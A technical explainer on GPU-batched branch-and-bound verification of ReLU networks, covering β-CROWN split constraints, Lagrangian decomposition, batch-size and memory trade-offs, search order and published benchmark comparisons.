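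This fallback guarantees completeness given unlimited time, but it is slow. BaBSR averaged about 0.9 seconds per branch on the Base network's easy and medium properties. At that rate, 12,000 LPs would take three hours on one CPU core, three times the limit in Xu and colleagues' experiments, unless closing parents removed most of them. The verifier also wastes GPU time before the fallback begins, because it keeps splitting empty subdomains that it hasn't detected.

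### Enforcing split constraints with β

Wang and colleagues removed the need for the LP solver with β-CROWN, which builds the split constraints into the backward pass. Suppose the verifier must minimize x₁ + x₂ when both inputs range from −1 to 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The true minimum is 0, but CROWN ignores the split constraint and returns −2, the value at (−1, −1).

β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of the constrained quantity and minimises

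(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂), with β ≥ 0.

At every input that satisfies the split, the subtracted part is zero or positive, so the new function is no higher than the old one there. Its minimum over the whole region is therefore still a valid lower bound for the subdomain. At inputs that violate the split, the function goes up, which makes them less likely to determine the minimum. In this case the minimum is −2|1 − β|:

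| β | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 |

A badly chosen β only loosens the bound, so the verifier can also tune β by gradient ascent and stop at any point. With β = 0, the method is the same as CROWN.

The backward pass needs only one change. After the ReLU step, the verifier subtracts β from the coefficient of each neuron with the split z ≥ 0 and adds β for each neuron with the split z < 0, using a separate β for every split neuron. This takes one addition per entry, so it can be batched just like the slopes.

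This change is enough to finish the proof for the network g. In the empty subdomain where the first neuron's constraint is x ≥ 0 and the second's is x < 0, the coefficient of x becomes 1 − β₁ + β₂. Setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 makes the coefficient zero and raises the bound from −1 to 0, which proves g ≥ 0 there. The other empty subdomain can be verified in the same way.

If split constraints contradict each other by a margin, the bound can grow without limit. In the first section's example, one neuron's input, x₁, must be negative and another's, x₁ − 0.5, must be non-negative. β-CROWN adds β₁x₁ − β₂(x₁ − 0.5) to the function. If both multipliers equal t, the x₁ terms cancel and leave 0.5t, so raising t eventually makes any bound positive. The verifier then drops the subdomain as if it had proved the property there, which is correct because the subdomain contains no inputs.

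With only a few tuning steps, the bound may not rise far enough to remove the empty subdomain from the pool. This wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof. Once every unstable neuron is split, no relaxations remain and the bound is a concave function of β, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a false peak. Wang and colleagues therefore proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete without an LP solver, provided that the verifier chooses its step sizes carefully at this stage. They note that in most real cases the search finishes or times out before it splits every unstable neuron, so the guarantee matters mainly in theory.

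In their experiments, they tuned α and β together with 20 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks.

β doesn't help everywhere. In the five-node tree for the small network, no choice of β improves any of the bounds. The LP for the subdomain p ≥ 0 in the previous section also gave −0.5, so there was nothing left to gain from enforcing the constraint.

### Matching and exceeding the LP bound

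If the intermediate-layer bounds are fixed, the best α and β give exactly the minimum of the subdomain's LP, including its split constraints. Wang and colleagues proved this through LP duality. Any non-negative multipliers on an LP's constraints give a lower bound on its minimum, and the best multipliers give the minimum exactly. PDLP, the GPU method for LPs in the previous section, searches for these multipliers directly.

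A backward pass of β-CROWN quickly computes a feasible set of dual variables for the LP. Each β is the dual variable of one split constraint. Each α describes how the total dual weight on the triangle's lower part is divided between its two sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. If the dual variables of these sides are μ and γ, then α = γ/(μ + γ). The backward pass determines all the other dual variables from α and β. Tuning α and β therefore searches the same space as the LP solver, with the same optimum.

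The network g is a small example of this. At x = 0, the triangles allow the first ReLU to output 0 and the second to output 0.5, so the LP's minimum is −0.5, the same bound that α = 0.5 gave.

Twenty steps usually end somewhat short of the optimum, so a single bound is often a little looser than the LP's. This matters little if the bound is already positive.

Bound propagation can also beat this LP, because the verifier can tune the intermediate-layer bounds as well. Consider a deeper network with

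z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) and f = 0.6 − ReLU(z),

where x again ranges from −1 to 1. Here z is always 0 and f is always 0.6. With the default slopes, CROWN puts z between −1 and 1. An LP built on these limits allows z to reach 0.5 and the last ReLU to reach (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so its bound on f is −0.15. If the verifier tunes the slopes that it uses to bound z, the limits shrink to −0.5 and 0.5. The triangle for the last ReLU is then smaller and allows at most 0.5, so the bound on f rises to 0.1. This proves the property without any splitting.

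An LP solver cannot make this improvement within one LP. The slope u/(u − l) multiplies z in the triangle's upper side, so letting l and u vary would make the constraint nonlinear. Gradient ascent does not need linear constraints. However, the tuned limits would help an LP just as much. When Xu and colleagues built a new LP from their tuned intermediate-layer limits, it gave a slightly tighter result than their own method. An LP verifier can also tighten the limits itself, as reluBaB does, but only by solving many more LPs.

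In principle, every neuron's lower and upper bound can have its own set of slopes and multipliers to tune. For a network with L layers of d neurons, the number of variables then grows as L²d², which is about 25 million for five layers of 1,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues share one set among all the neurons of a layer, which reduces the growth to L²d, or about 25,000 in the same example.

Even so, they found recomputing the intermediate-layer bounds at every node too slow, so they compute them once for the whole region and afterwards update only the limits of the split neurons. De Palma and colleagues made the same choice, reasoning that bounding the output took so little time on a GPU that even quick intermediate-layer bounds could take up a large part of each round. For reluBaB on the small ACAS networks, however, recomputing these bounds with LPs at every node made up for the time it took.

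Because of this choice, the advantage over the LP comes mainly from tuning at the root. Below the root, each subdomain's bound can at best equal that of an LP with the same fixed limits.

### The batched loop

The branch-and-bound loop stays almost the same when the verifier works in batches. Each step now handles up to n subdomains instead of one:

```
compute intermediate-layer bounds and a lower bound for the whole region
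pool = [whole region] if its bound is negative, otherwise empty

while pool is not empty:
    batch    = take out up to n subdomains with the lowest bounds
    neurons  = pick one unstable neuron for each subdomain in batch
    children = split each subdomain on its neuron        (up to 2n)
    bounds   = tune α and β for all children together    (on the GPU)
    if the network's output is negative at a child's minimising input:
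        return "counterexample"
    pool     = pool + the children whose bound is negative

return "proved"
```

De Palma and colleagues take the subdomains with the lowest bounds first. The counterexample check uses the input that minimises the linear function at the end of the backward pass. This input may violate a split constraint, but any input in the original region with a negative output still disproves the property. The verifier can also run the network on all these inputs in one batch.

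The loop starts slowly because the pool contains only one subdomain. The number of open subdomains at most doubles each round, so a batch of 1,024 takes at least ten rounds to fill. Xu and colleagues point out that the verifier can instead split one subdomain on several neurons at once, so a batch of n subdomains can cover log₂(n) levels of the tree below a single node.

In the small network, splitting the whole region on p and q together creates four subdomains, all with bounds of at least 0.5. The search still bounds five subdomains, but in two passes instead of three. In a larger tree, this shortcut also creates subdomains that a step-by-step search would never need, because it would already have closed their parents. The shortcut saves time when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

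Fast bounding methods also make it possible to choose better splits. BaBSR scores every unstable neuron with a rough formula that requires a single backward pass, so the GPU can score a whole batch at once. Filtered smart branching, a method from De Palma and colleagues, uses scores of this kind only to shortlist up to two neurons per layer. It then bounds both children of each candidate with a fast method such as CROWN, takes the lower of the two bounds as the candidate's new score, and splits the neuron with the highest score. This favours splits that improve both children, because a split that closes one child and leaves the other unchanged may not shorten the search much.

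One disadvantage of batching is that easy and hard subdomains get the same number of steps, so that number is a compromise. A subdomain whose bound turns positive after three steps still takes up a place in the batch while the others continue, unless the verifier removes it.

### Lagrangian decomposition

Lagrangian decomposition is an alternative to CROWN for computing bounds in batches. Bunel, De Palma and others published a method based on it in 2020, which De Palma and colleagues later extended. The method starts from the same triangle relaxation as the LP and cuts the network into pieces that are easy to solve separately.

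Each cut goes through the inputs z of one hidden layer. The piece before the cut computes one copy of these inputs, z_A, and the piece after it uses another, z_B. The original problem requires the two copies to be equal. The method drops this requirement and instead adds a term ρ(z_B − z_A) to the objective f for each neuron, where ρ is that neuron's multiplier. These terms are zero when the copies agree, so the minimum of the new objective is a lower bound on the original minimum for any ρ, positive or negative.

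The pieces are now independent, and each has a simple solution. In the first piece, the GPU sets each network input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. In each later piece, it treats each ReLU separately. The minimum of a linear function over a triangle lies at a corner, so the GPU evaluates the function at the three corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) and keeps the lowest value.

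For the small network, the method minimises

2.5 − h₁ − h₂ + ρ₁(p_B − p_A) + ρ₂(q_B − q_A).

With both Lagrange multipliers at zero, each ReLU's minimum is at the corner (2, 2) and contributes −2, so the bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, the same as interval arithmetic alone gave in the first section. The ReLU minima set p_B = q_B = 2. Every input is optimal for the first piece, including (0, 0), which gives p_A = q_A = 0. The copies then differ by 2, so the method raises the multipliers.

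With both multipliers at 0.5, each ReLU contributes −1, the minimum of −1, 0 and −1. The first piece contributes the minimum of −x₁, which is also −1. The bound is now 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which equals the LP's value.

These Lagrange multipliers are the row [−0.5, −0.5] that CROWN computed on (p, q), with the signs reversed. De Palma and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, some set of multipliers reproduces the bound of any propagation method such as CROWN, and that one backward pass finds that set. The method can therefore start from CROWN's bound and improve it. With the best multipliers, its bound equals the LP's minimum.

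The method took split constraints into account before β-CROWN existed. It enforces them as limits on the copies, so a neuron with the split z ≥ 0 gets a copy z_B that cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues criticise the method because it typically needs hundreds of steps to come close to the LP's minimum and cannot easily tune the intermediate-layer bounds at the same time.

The method improves its bounds gradually, so the verifier has to decide when to stop. De Palma and colleagues found that each extra step adds less than the one before, and that splits add less the deeper they are in the tree. Their verifier, BaDNB, therefore begins with few steps per subdomain and increases this number during the search. It keeps a running average of how much a split raises the bound from parent to child. It also measures how much a longer run would tighten the bound on a test subdomain, and scales this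 gain down to account for the extra time. If doubling the steps raised the test bound by 0.4 and took twice as long, BaDNB would switch to the longer run once splits were raising bounds by less than 0.2 on average.

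## Batch size, GPU memory and subdomains per second

The number of subdomains a GPU verifier bounds per second depends mainly on how many it bounds at once. Larger batches raise throughput until the GPU's arithmetic units are all busy or its memory is full, but many searches never have enough open subdomains to reach either limit.

### The time for one batch

Part of the time for a batch does not depend on how many subdomains it contains. The CPU has to launch every matrix operation, and the GPU has to work through the layers and the tuning steps in order. The rest of the time grows with the number of subdomains, B. A simple model is

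t(B) = t₀ + t₁B,

and throughput is B/t(B). Suppose that, with ten tuning steps per batch, t₀ is 50 milliseconds and t₁ is 0.05 milliseconds. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

| Batch size | Time per batch | Subdomains per second | Fixed part of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms | 20 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 55 ms | 1,800 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100 ms | 10,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 550 ms | 18,000 | 9% |

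Throughput cannot exceed 1/t₁, which is 20,000 subdomains per second here. It reaches half of that limit at a batch size of t₀/t₁, or 1,000. Beyond this point, throughput grows much more slowly than memory use. Increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 takes about ten times the memory and raises throughput by a factor of 1.8.

Xu and colleagues also ran their verifier with a batch size of 1, which gives a rough check on the model. On the easy properties of the Base network, verification took 94.1 seconds on average with one subdomain at a time and 11.9 seconds with batches of up to 400. The batched runs needed 2,589 branches on average. If the unbatched runs built trees of about the same size, they took about 36 milliseconds per branch. The same calculation gives 39 milliseconds for the medium properties, so the illustrative t₀ is the right order of magnitude.

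The gain from batching was much smaller than the model predicts. The batched runs handled about 220 branches per second, whereas the model gives 5,700 subdomains per second for a batch size of 400. Batching made the verifier 8 times faster on the easy properties, although the theoretical limit for a batch of 400 is 400 times. There are several possible reasons:

- Each subdomain may take far longer than 0.05 milliseconds on their GPU, a GTX 1080 Ti from 2017.
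- Many batches may have contained far fewer than 400 subdomains.
- The averages also include the 100 tuning steps for the whole region, the choice of splits and any LPs on the CPU.

Two averages per network are not enough to separate these causes. The gain was 8.6 times on the medium properties and 3.5 times on the Deep network. It was only about 2 times on the hard properties and on the Wide network, but some of those runs were cut off at the one-hour limit, which probably hides part of the gain.

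### More steps or more rows

A verifier can use extra computation to tighten a bound in two ways. It can take more tuning steps, which run one after another, so in the model twice as many steps double both t₀ and t₁. Or it can push more rows of coefficients through the network in the same pass, for example to recompute some intermediate-layer bounds. The GPU handles those rows in parallel, so they raise only t₁.

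| Batch size | Original time | Twice the steps | Twice the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 ms | 110 ms | 60 ms |
| 10,000 | 550 ms | 1,100 ms | 1,050 ms |

As explained in the CPU section, a bound that takes k times as long per node reduces total time only if it shrinks the tree by more than a factor of k. Doubling the steps gives k = 2 at any batch size. Doubling the rows gives k = 1.09 at a batch size of 100, so the tree needs to shrink by only about 8%. At a batch size of 10,000, k rises to 1.91, and the tree needs to shrink by nearly half. Tighter bounds therefore add the least time per node when the GPU has spare capacity and the additional work can run in parallel.

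A verifier can reasonably take many more steps on the whole region than on a later subdomain, because the region is alone in its batch and the verifier usually reuses its intermediate-layer bounds for every subdomain below it. In the model, the 100 steps that Xu and colleagues took on the whole region last half a second in total and run only once.

A child differs from its parent by one split, so the parent's α and β are usually close to good values for the child. The verifier copies them, sets the new neuron's β to zero and needs fewer tuning steps to reach a useful bound, similar to warm-starting an LP solver.

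### Filling the first batches

The model gives 10,000 subdomains per second at a batch size of 1,000, but only if 1,000 subdomains are available. The pool starts with one subdomain and at most doubles each round, so even if no branch closes early, the first ten batches contain only 1,023 subdomains in total. These ten batches take 551 milliseconds, whereas a single batch of 1,023 subdomains would take 101 milliseconds.

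Small trees therefore never reach high throughput. With unlimited batch sizes, searches as small and as large as those that Ren and colleagues recorded would go as follows in the model:

| Tree | Batches | Time | Subdomains per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 nodes, as balanced as possible | 8 | 0.41 s | 400 |
| 2,535 nodes, as balanced as possible | 12 | 0.73 s | 3,500 |
| 2,535 nodes, one child of every split closes | 1,268 | 63.5 s | 40 |

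In the last row, only one subdomain is open at a time, so every batch after the first contains just its two children. The GPU computes the same number of bounds as in the second row but takes 87 times as long. Real trees fall between these extremes. A larger GPU would not speed up the last search, but a tighter bound that shortened its single long branch would.

When the pool holds fewer subdomains than the batch size, Xu and colleagues' verifier takes the whole pool. Splitting one subdomain on several neurons at once would fill the batch sooner. Splitting the whole region on seven neurons creates 128 subdomains, which take 56 milliseconds in one batch. Reaching the same depth one split at a time takes seven batches and about 360 milliseconds. Even if most of the 128 subdomains turn out to be unnecessary, they account for only about 6 of the 56 milliseconds. However, the verifier must choose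 all seven neurons from the scores at the whole region, whereas a step-by-step search can choose a different neuron in each branch after seeing the effect of the earlier splits.

A verifier can also fill a batch with subdomains from several properties of the same network. An image classifier with ten classes has nine margins to prove, and their subdomains can share a batch because they use the same weights. The verifier only has to start each row's bound computation from that row's margin.

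### What takes up GPU memory

The GPU stores one copy of the weights whatever the batch size B, but the memory for everything that differs between subdomains grows in proportion to B. The following figures are again illustrative and assume a network with 3,000 ReLUs and a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

A lower bound on the output needs one row of coefficients, with one entry per ReLU across all the layers. In 32-bit arithmetic each entry takes 4 bytes, so the row takes 12 kB. If that were all, 24 GB would hold two million subdomains. Tuning adds considerably more:

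| Data for one subdomain | Memory |
|---|---|
| Row of coefficients | 12 kB |
| Limits l and u for every ReLU | 24 kB |
| Slopes α, their gradients and two running averages for Adam | 48 kB |
| Multipliers β with the same extras | 48 kB |
| **Total** | **132 kB** |

At 132 kB each, about 180,000 subdomains still fit in GPU memory. In the model, throughput is almost at its limit with far smaller batches, so memory is not a constraint when bounding only the output of a network of this size.

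Recomputing intermediate-layer bounds takes much more memory. The verifier can skip stable neurons, because a neuron that is stable in a subdomain is also stable in all its children. If it recomputes bounds for 1,000 neurons in every subdomain, each neuron needs its own row, so the rows alone take up to 12 MB per subdomain and the GPU holds about 2,000 subdomains. The actual memory use is somewhat lower because a pass that starts in an early layer crosses fewer ReLUs.

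Computing time also grows. If a subdomain needs 1,000 times as many rows, t₁ rises from 0.05 to about 50 milliseconds, and throughput cannot exceed 20 subdomains per second at any batch size. The tree would have to shrink by a factor of several hundred to make up for this. Verifiers therefore usually keep the intermediate-layer bounds computed for the whole region or refresh only some of them. By default, auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library that α,β-CROWN uses, tunes only the last layer's bounds and holds the intermediate ones fixed, according to its *Bound Options* documentation.

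Tuning separate slopes for each intermediate neuron takes even more memory than the rows. With 1,000 neurons and up to 3,000 slopes for each, the slopes, gradients and running averages take 48 MB per subdomain. Together with the 12 MB of rows, this leaves room for only 400 subdomains. auto_LiRPA can share one set of slopes within each layer, as Wang and colleagues do, which saves memory but makes the bounds slightly looser and still leaves the 12 MB of rows.

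The simplest way for a verifier to find the largest batch that fits in GPU memory is to start with a small batch, measure how much memory it takes and enlarge the next one accordingly. A fixed batch size has to leave a margin, because a run that runs out of memory fails.

### Published settings

Xu and colleagues set the batch size to 400 for the Base network and 200 for Wide and Deep. These settings roughly match the memory calculation. Wide has about twice as many ReLUs as Base, so half as many subdomains use about the same memory. Deep has only 18% more ReLUs than Base, but it has more layers.

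Settings for other networks differ much more. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, lists settings for the ACAS networks from the developers of α,β-CROWN, with a batch size of 1,000 and plain CROWN as the bounding method. Alberti added the same batch size and method to CAISAR, another verification platform, in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*. A comment there defines the batch size as the number of subdomains the GPU computes in parallel.

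zhouxingshi, in *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, chose almost the opposite settings for ml4acopf, a benchmark of networks for planning power supply on electricity grids. The batch size is only 64, and the verifier takes many tuning steps.

| Networks | Batch size | Steps for the whole region | Steps for later batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 400 | 100 | up to 10 |
| Wide and Deep | 200 | 100 | up to 10 |
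| ACAS | 1,000 | plain CROWN | plain CROWN |
| ml4acopf | 64 | 200 | 50 |

In the model, the last two rows differ by a factor of about 400 in subdomains per second, ignoring the difference in network size. If ten steps take 50 + 0.05B milliseconds, the ml4acopf settings of 50 steps for 64 subdomains take 266 milliseconds, which is about 240 subdomains per second. With the ACAS settings, one pass of plain CROWN over 1,000 subdomains takes 10 milliseconds, or 100,000 subdomains per second. A verifier with the ml4acopf settings therefore depends on each bound closing a large part of the tree, while one with the ACAS settings has time to bound many subdomains that don't help close it.

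During long tuning, the bounds of some subdomains may turn positive early. auto_LiRPA can check each subdomain in the batch separately against a threshold. It also saves the best bound so far with its α and β, because a later step can overshoot and make the bound worse. A verifier could use the threshold check to remove proved subdomains from the batch between steps. Removal shortens the remaining steps only if t₁B is a large part of the time, and reorganising the batch takes time too. The ml4acopf file switches removal off. With 64 subdomains, the model gives 53 milliseconds for ten steps, of which the subdomains account for 3, so removing half of them would save at most about 1.5 milliseconds.

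### Time spent outside the bounds

For each batch, the verifier also has to take subdomains out of the pool, choose splits, create the children, and put the unproved ones back. If this work takes a time h per subdomain, a batch of B subdomains takes t₀ + (t₁ + h)B. Suppose a single-threaded CPU program needs 0.1 milliseconds per subdomain. A batch of 1,000 then takes 200 milliseconds instead of 100, and the upper limit on throughput falls from 20,000 to about 6,700 subdomains per second. A GPU twice as fast would raise that limit only to 8,000. To avoid this, a verifier has to handle the pool in batches too, with operations on whole arrays instead of a loop over subdomains.

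A verifier can keep the pool of open subdomains in main memory, which is usually larger than GPU memory, and copy each batch to the GPU. Xu and colleagues instead capped the pool to fit GPU memory. For the network with 3,000 ReLUs, the limits and the parent's slopes take up 36 kB per subdomain, so a million open subdomains take up 36 GB. Copying a batch of 1,000, or 36 MB, over a 16 GB per second connection takes about 2 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 100 milliseconds spent bounding it.

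Copying becomes the bottleneck if every subdomain has its own slopes for 1,000 intermediate neurons. The slopes take up 12 MB per subdomain and 12 GB per batch, and copying them takes 0.75 seconds each way. The verifier can copy less data by storing less and recomputing more. For example, if it doesn't recompute the intermediate-layer bounds for each subdomain, they differ from those of the whole region only at the split neurons. The pool then only has to store a list of each subdomain's splits, which takes a few hundred bytes even for a branch 50 splits deep.

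**Choosing splits.** In a network with three hidden layers, filtered smart branching shortlists up to six neurons, adding up to 12 quick, untuned bounds per subdomain. The GPU can compute them all in one pass, so they take little extra time in a small batch. In a large batch, they can take time comparable to tuning. A tuning step takes about as long as two backward passes, so ten steps require roughly as much arithmetic as 20 passes.

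The ml4acopf file allows 200 candidates per choice. If the verifier bounds both children of every candidate, it computes 400 bounds for each subdomain before splitting it, or 25,600 for a batch of 64.

Most verification on GPUs uses 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Using 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors much smaller but doubles the memory per entry, which halves the largest possible batch. Many data-centre GPUs do 64-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, whereas consumer models such as the GTX 1080 Ti do it at 1/32 of the speed.

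If t₁ doubles, the model's throughput at a batch size of 1,000 falls from 10,000 to about 6,700 subdomains per second. If t₁ becomes 32 times as large, it falls to about 600. At a batch size of 1, throughput barely changes in either case, because the fixed time makes up most of the total.

Rounding matters most when a bound is close to zero. Errors in the sixth digit don't change the sign of a bound of 0.3, but they may be the only reason a bound of 0.0000001 is positive. A verifier could run the search in 32-bit arithmetic and recompute only the subdomains whose bounds are barely positive in 64-bit arithmetic. This makes a wrong proof less likely but doesn't rule one out, since 64-bit arithmetic also rounds.

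### Splitting the input region

Subdomains take the least memory, and searches usually produce the most of them, when the network has few inputs and the verifier splits the input region instead of the neurons. Each subdomain is then a box, stored as a lower and an upper bound for each input. The ACAS networks have five inputs, so each box takes ten numbers, or 40 bytes, and a million open subdomains fit into 40 MB.

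The boxes also simplify the bounding. A smaller box needs no β multipliers, because the last step of the backward pass already minimises over exactly that box. Each subdomain in a batch just has its own centre and widths. Splits cannot contradict each other, since every half of a box contains inputs.

Halving an input also tends to narrow the limits of many neurons at once. The small network from the earlier sections, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows this well. Splitting x₁ at 0 changes the limits of both ReLUs:

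| Range of x₁ | Limits for both ReLU inputs | CROWN's linear function | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 1.17 − 0.67x₁ | 1.17 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 1.17 − 1.33x₁ | −0.17 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 1.3 − 1.2x₁ | 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 1.7 − 1.6x₁ | 0.1 |

The verifier never splits x₂, which cancels out of the linear function. The search needs five nodes, as many as with neuron splits. But the bound for the half with x₁ from 0 to 1 already improves from −0.5 to −0.17, whereas splitting on p left the open child at −0.5.

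To gain from this effect, the verifier must recompute the intermediate-layer bounds in every box. This takes little memory for a network as small as ACAS, which has six layers of 50 neurons. A row for a neuron in the sixth layer has 250 entries, one for each neuron in the five earlier layers. The rows for all 300 neurons total 37,500 entries, or 150 kB. A 24 GB GPU could hold about 160,000 subdomains with all their intermediate rows, compared with 2,000 for the larger network above. Control problems often have few inputs too, and the tens of thousands of subdomains per batch that Li and colleagues reported are plausible at this scale.

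Choosing a split is also easy when there are only five inputs to split on. The verifier can try each input, compute bounds for both halves of the box (ten bounds in all), and take the best split.

Xu and colleagues note that the computation needed for input splitting grows exponentially with the input dimension. If a property requires cutting each input's range into 16 parts, five inputs give 16⁵, or about one million boxes, which take just under a minute at 18,000 subdomains per second. Ten inputs give about 1.1 trillion boxes, which would take almost two years. Branch and bound needs fewer boxes than a full grid because it closes large boxes wherever the bound is positive. Even so, higher throughput can only make up for a few more inputs, since doubling the number of GPUs only makes up for cutting one more input's range in half.

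### The order of the search

If the property holds, the verifier has to close every branch, so the order barely matters. When the rule for choosing splits depends only on the subdomain being split, the verifier builds the same tree and bounds the same number of subdomains in any order.

The search order does change the size of the pool. In a tree where no branch closes before depth 20, a breadth-first search, which finishes each level before starting the next, reaches about a million open subdomains. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before turning to the next, never has more than about 20 open, which is too few to fill a batch. A GPU verifier needs enough open subdomains to fill the next few batches, but not so many that they exhaust the memory. Taking the newest subdomains first, a full batch at a time, achieves this.

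If the property is false, the search ends as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample, so exploring subdomains in a good order can save most of the work. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABONN, a verifier built on this idea. In its example, the whole region has a bound of −2.7 and its two children have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. A breadth-first search splits both children, creating seven subdomains in total, and finds a counterexample in one of the four grandchildren. ABONN splits the child with the lower bound first and finds the same counterexample after five subdomains.

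ABONN gives each open subdomain a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · bound/lowest bound

K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The first term favours deep subdomains because their relaxations are tighter, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real violation. The second term is close to 1 for the subdomains with the lowest bounds. Subdomains that the verifier has proved score minus infinity, and those with a confirmed counterexample score plus infinity.

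To pick the next subdomain, ABONN starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it compares the two children by the best score found below them, plus a bonus for a child whose branch it has explored less:

bonus = c · √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of subdomains created so far in the parent's branch, n is the number in the child's branch, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps the search from staying in one branch when the scores are misleading. This technique is called Monte Carlo tree search. Fukuda and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and c = 0.2.

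ABONN was tested against a breadth-first version of the same verifier and against α,β-CROWN on 552 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table lists how many problems each verifier solved.

| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
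| CIFAR-10 Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

On the small MNIST networks, the order made little difference, and ABONN solved slightly fewer problems than the breadth-first search. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it solved about three to four times as many. Fukuda and colleagues also reported false and true properties separately for two of the networks. On the two-layer MNIST network, ABONN was better on the false properties and about equal on the true ones, as the argument above predicts. On the Deep network, it was faster on the true ones as well. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that the order influenced which neurons the verifier split, which would require a splitting rule that depends on more than the subdomain itself. They left the question to future work.

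These results are weak evidence of how α,β-CROWN performs on a GPU. Fukuda and colleagues ran the experiments on a machine with eight CPU cores and don't mention a GPU, so α,β-CROWN probably ran without the hardware it relies on. Also, most of the gain over the breadth-first search may come from processing subproblems with low bounds first, which GPU verifiers such as De Palma and colleagues' BaDNB already do.

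Batching also makes the order less important. In the example with the bound of −2.7, a GPU bounds the two children in one batch and the four grandchildren in the next. Breadth-first search and ABONN's order then both take three batches, although ABONN's order bounds two fewer subdomains. The order affects the time only once the pool holds more subdomains than fit into a batch.

A verifier can also look for counterexamples before branching. The ml4acopf file, for example, configures an attack with 100 restarts. Each restart begins at a different input and follows the gradient towards lower outputs of the real network, without relaxation. The restarts form a batch of ordinary network evaluations, which a GPU handles very quickly. The search order then matters only for false properties whose counterexamples the attack misses.

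## Many loose bounds against few tight ones: the measured results

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with ten other verifiers on 100 properties for each of the CIFAR-10 networks Base, Wide and Deep. Each verifier had one hour per property. On Base, BaBSR bounded about a thousand subdomains per property with LPs, while β-CROWN bounded about half a million on a GPU.

Verifying each property means determining whether a change of at most ε per pixel can make the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. The benchmark's creators chose ε for each image by binary search, so that the problem would be neither trivial nor hopeless for BaBSR. The networks were trained with a fast, loose bound in the objective, which probably helps verifiers that use loose bounds. Xu and colleagues report 3,756 ReLUs for Deep, but the layer sizes that De Palma and colleagues list add up to 6,756,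 about twice as many as Base has. The larger count would explain why Xu and colleagues halved their batch size for Deep.

### Time per branch on Base

Five of the verifiers choose their splits with the BaBSR rule and differ mainly in how they compute bounds. The time per branch below is the average time divided by the average number of branches.

| Bounding method | Solved | Average time | Branches | Time per branch | Average time if solved |
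|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPs on a CPU (BaBSR) | 64 | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 2.3 s | 1,675 s |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 80 | 808 s | 195,480 | 4.1 ms | 110 s |
| CROWN with tuned α (Fast-and-Complete) | 83 | 695 s | 119,523 | 5.8 ms | 100 s |
| Active set | 93 | 382 s | 12,005 | 32 ms | 140 s |
| β-CROWN | 94 | 226 s | 509,609 | 0.44 ms | 11 s |

β-CROWN processed 500 times as many branches as the LP method but took about 1/5,200 of the time per branch, so it finished in about a tenth of the time. By the rule from the CPU section, the LP's tighter bounds would have had to shrink the tree by a factor of 5,200 to match β-CROWN's total time.

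The factor of 500 is a poor measure of how much looser β-CROWN's bounds are, because timeouts cut the trees short. At 0.44 milliseconds per branch, one hour allows about 8.1 million branches. The six properties that β-CROWN failed to solve therefore account for roughly 487,000 of its average of 509,609 branches. The other 94 needed at most about 24,000 branches each on average. The same calculation gives an average of about 720 branches for each of the 64 properties that BaBSR solved, which were presumably the easier ones.

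The timeouts also distort the running times. The last column assumes that a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, as in De Palma and colleagues' experiments. On that assumption, timeouts account for 216 of β-CROWN's 226 seconds.

The hardware also differs. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on an RTX 3090, a GPU from 2020, and took the other rows from earlier publications. Xu and colleagues ran Fast-and-Complete on the older GTX 1080 Ti. Part of the gap between 5.8 and 0.44 milliseconds therefore comes from the newer GPU and its larger batches. Papers may also count branches differently, since one split creates two subdomains.

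Xu and colleagues' experiments give a better estimate of how much the trees grow. They ran BaBSR and Fast-and-Complete on the same machine, and both verifiers solved every easy and medium property of Base within the hour.

| Properties | Bounding method | Branches | Time per branch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | LP | 585 | 0.89 s | 522 s |
| Easy | CROWN with tuned α | 2,589 | 4.6 ms | 11.9 s |
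| Medium | LP | 1,471 | 0.91 s | 1,335 s |
| Medium | CROWN with tuned α | 9,233 | 4.6 ms | 42.0 s |

Here the looser bounds made the tree 4.4 to 6.3 times as large, or two to three levels deeper, while each branch took about 1/200 of the time. The tree-size factors may be slightly too high for the easy properties, because the benchmark selects those by BaBSR's running time, which favours properties where BaBSR's tree happened to be small.

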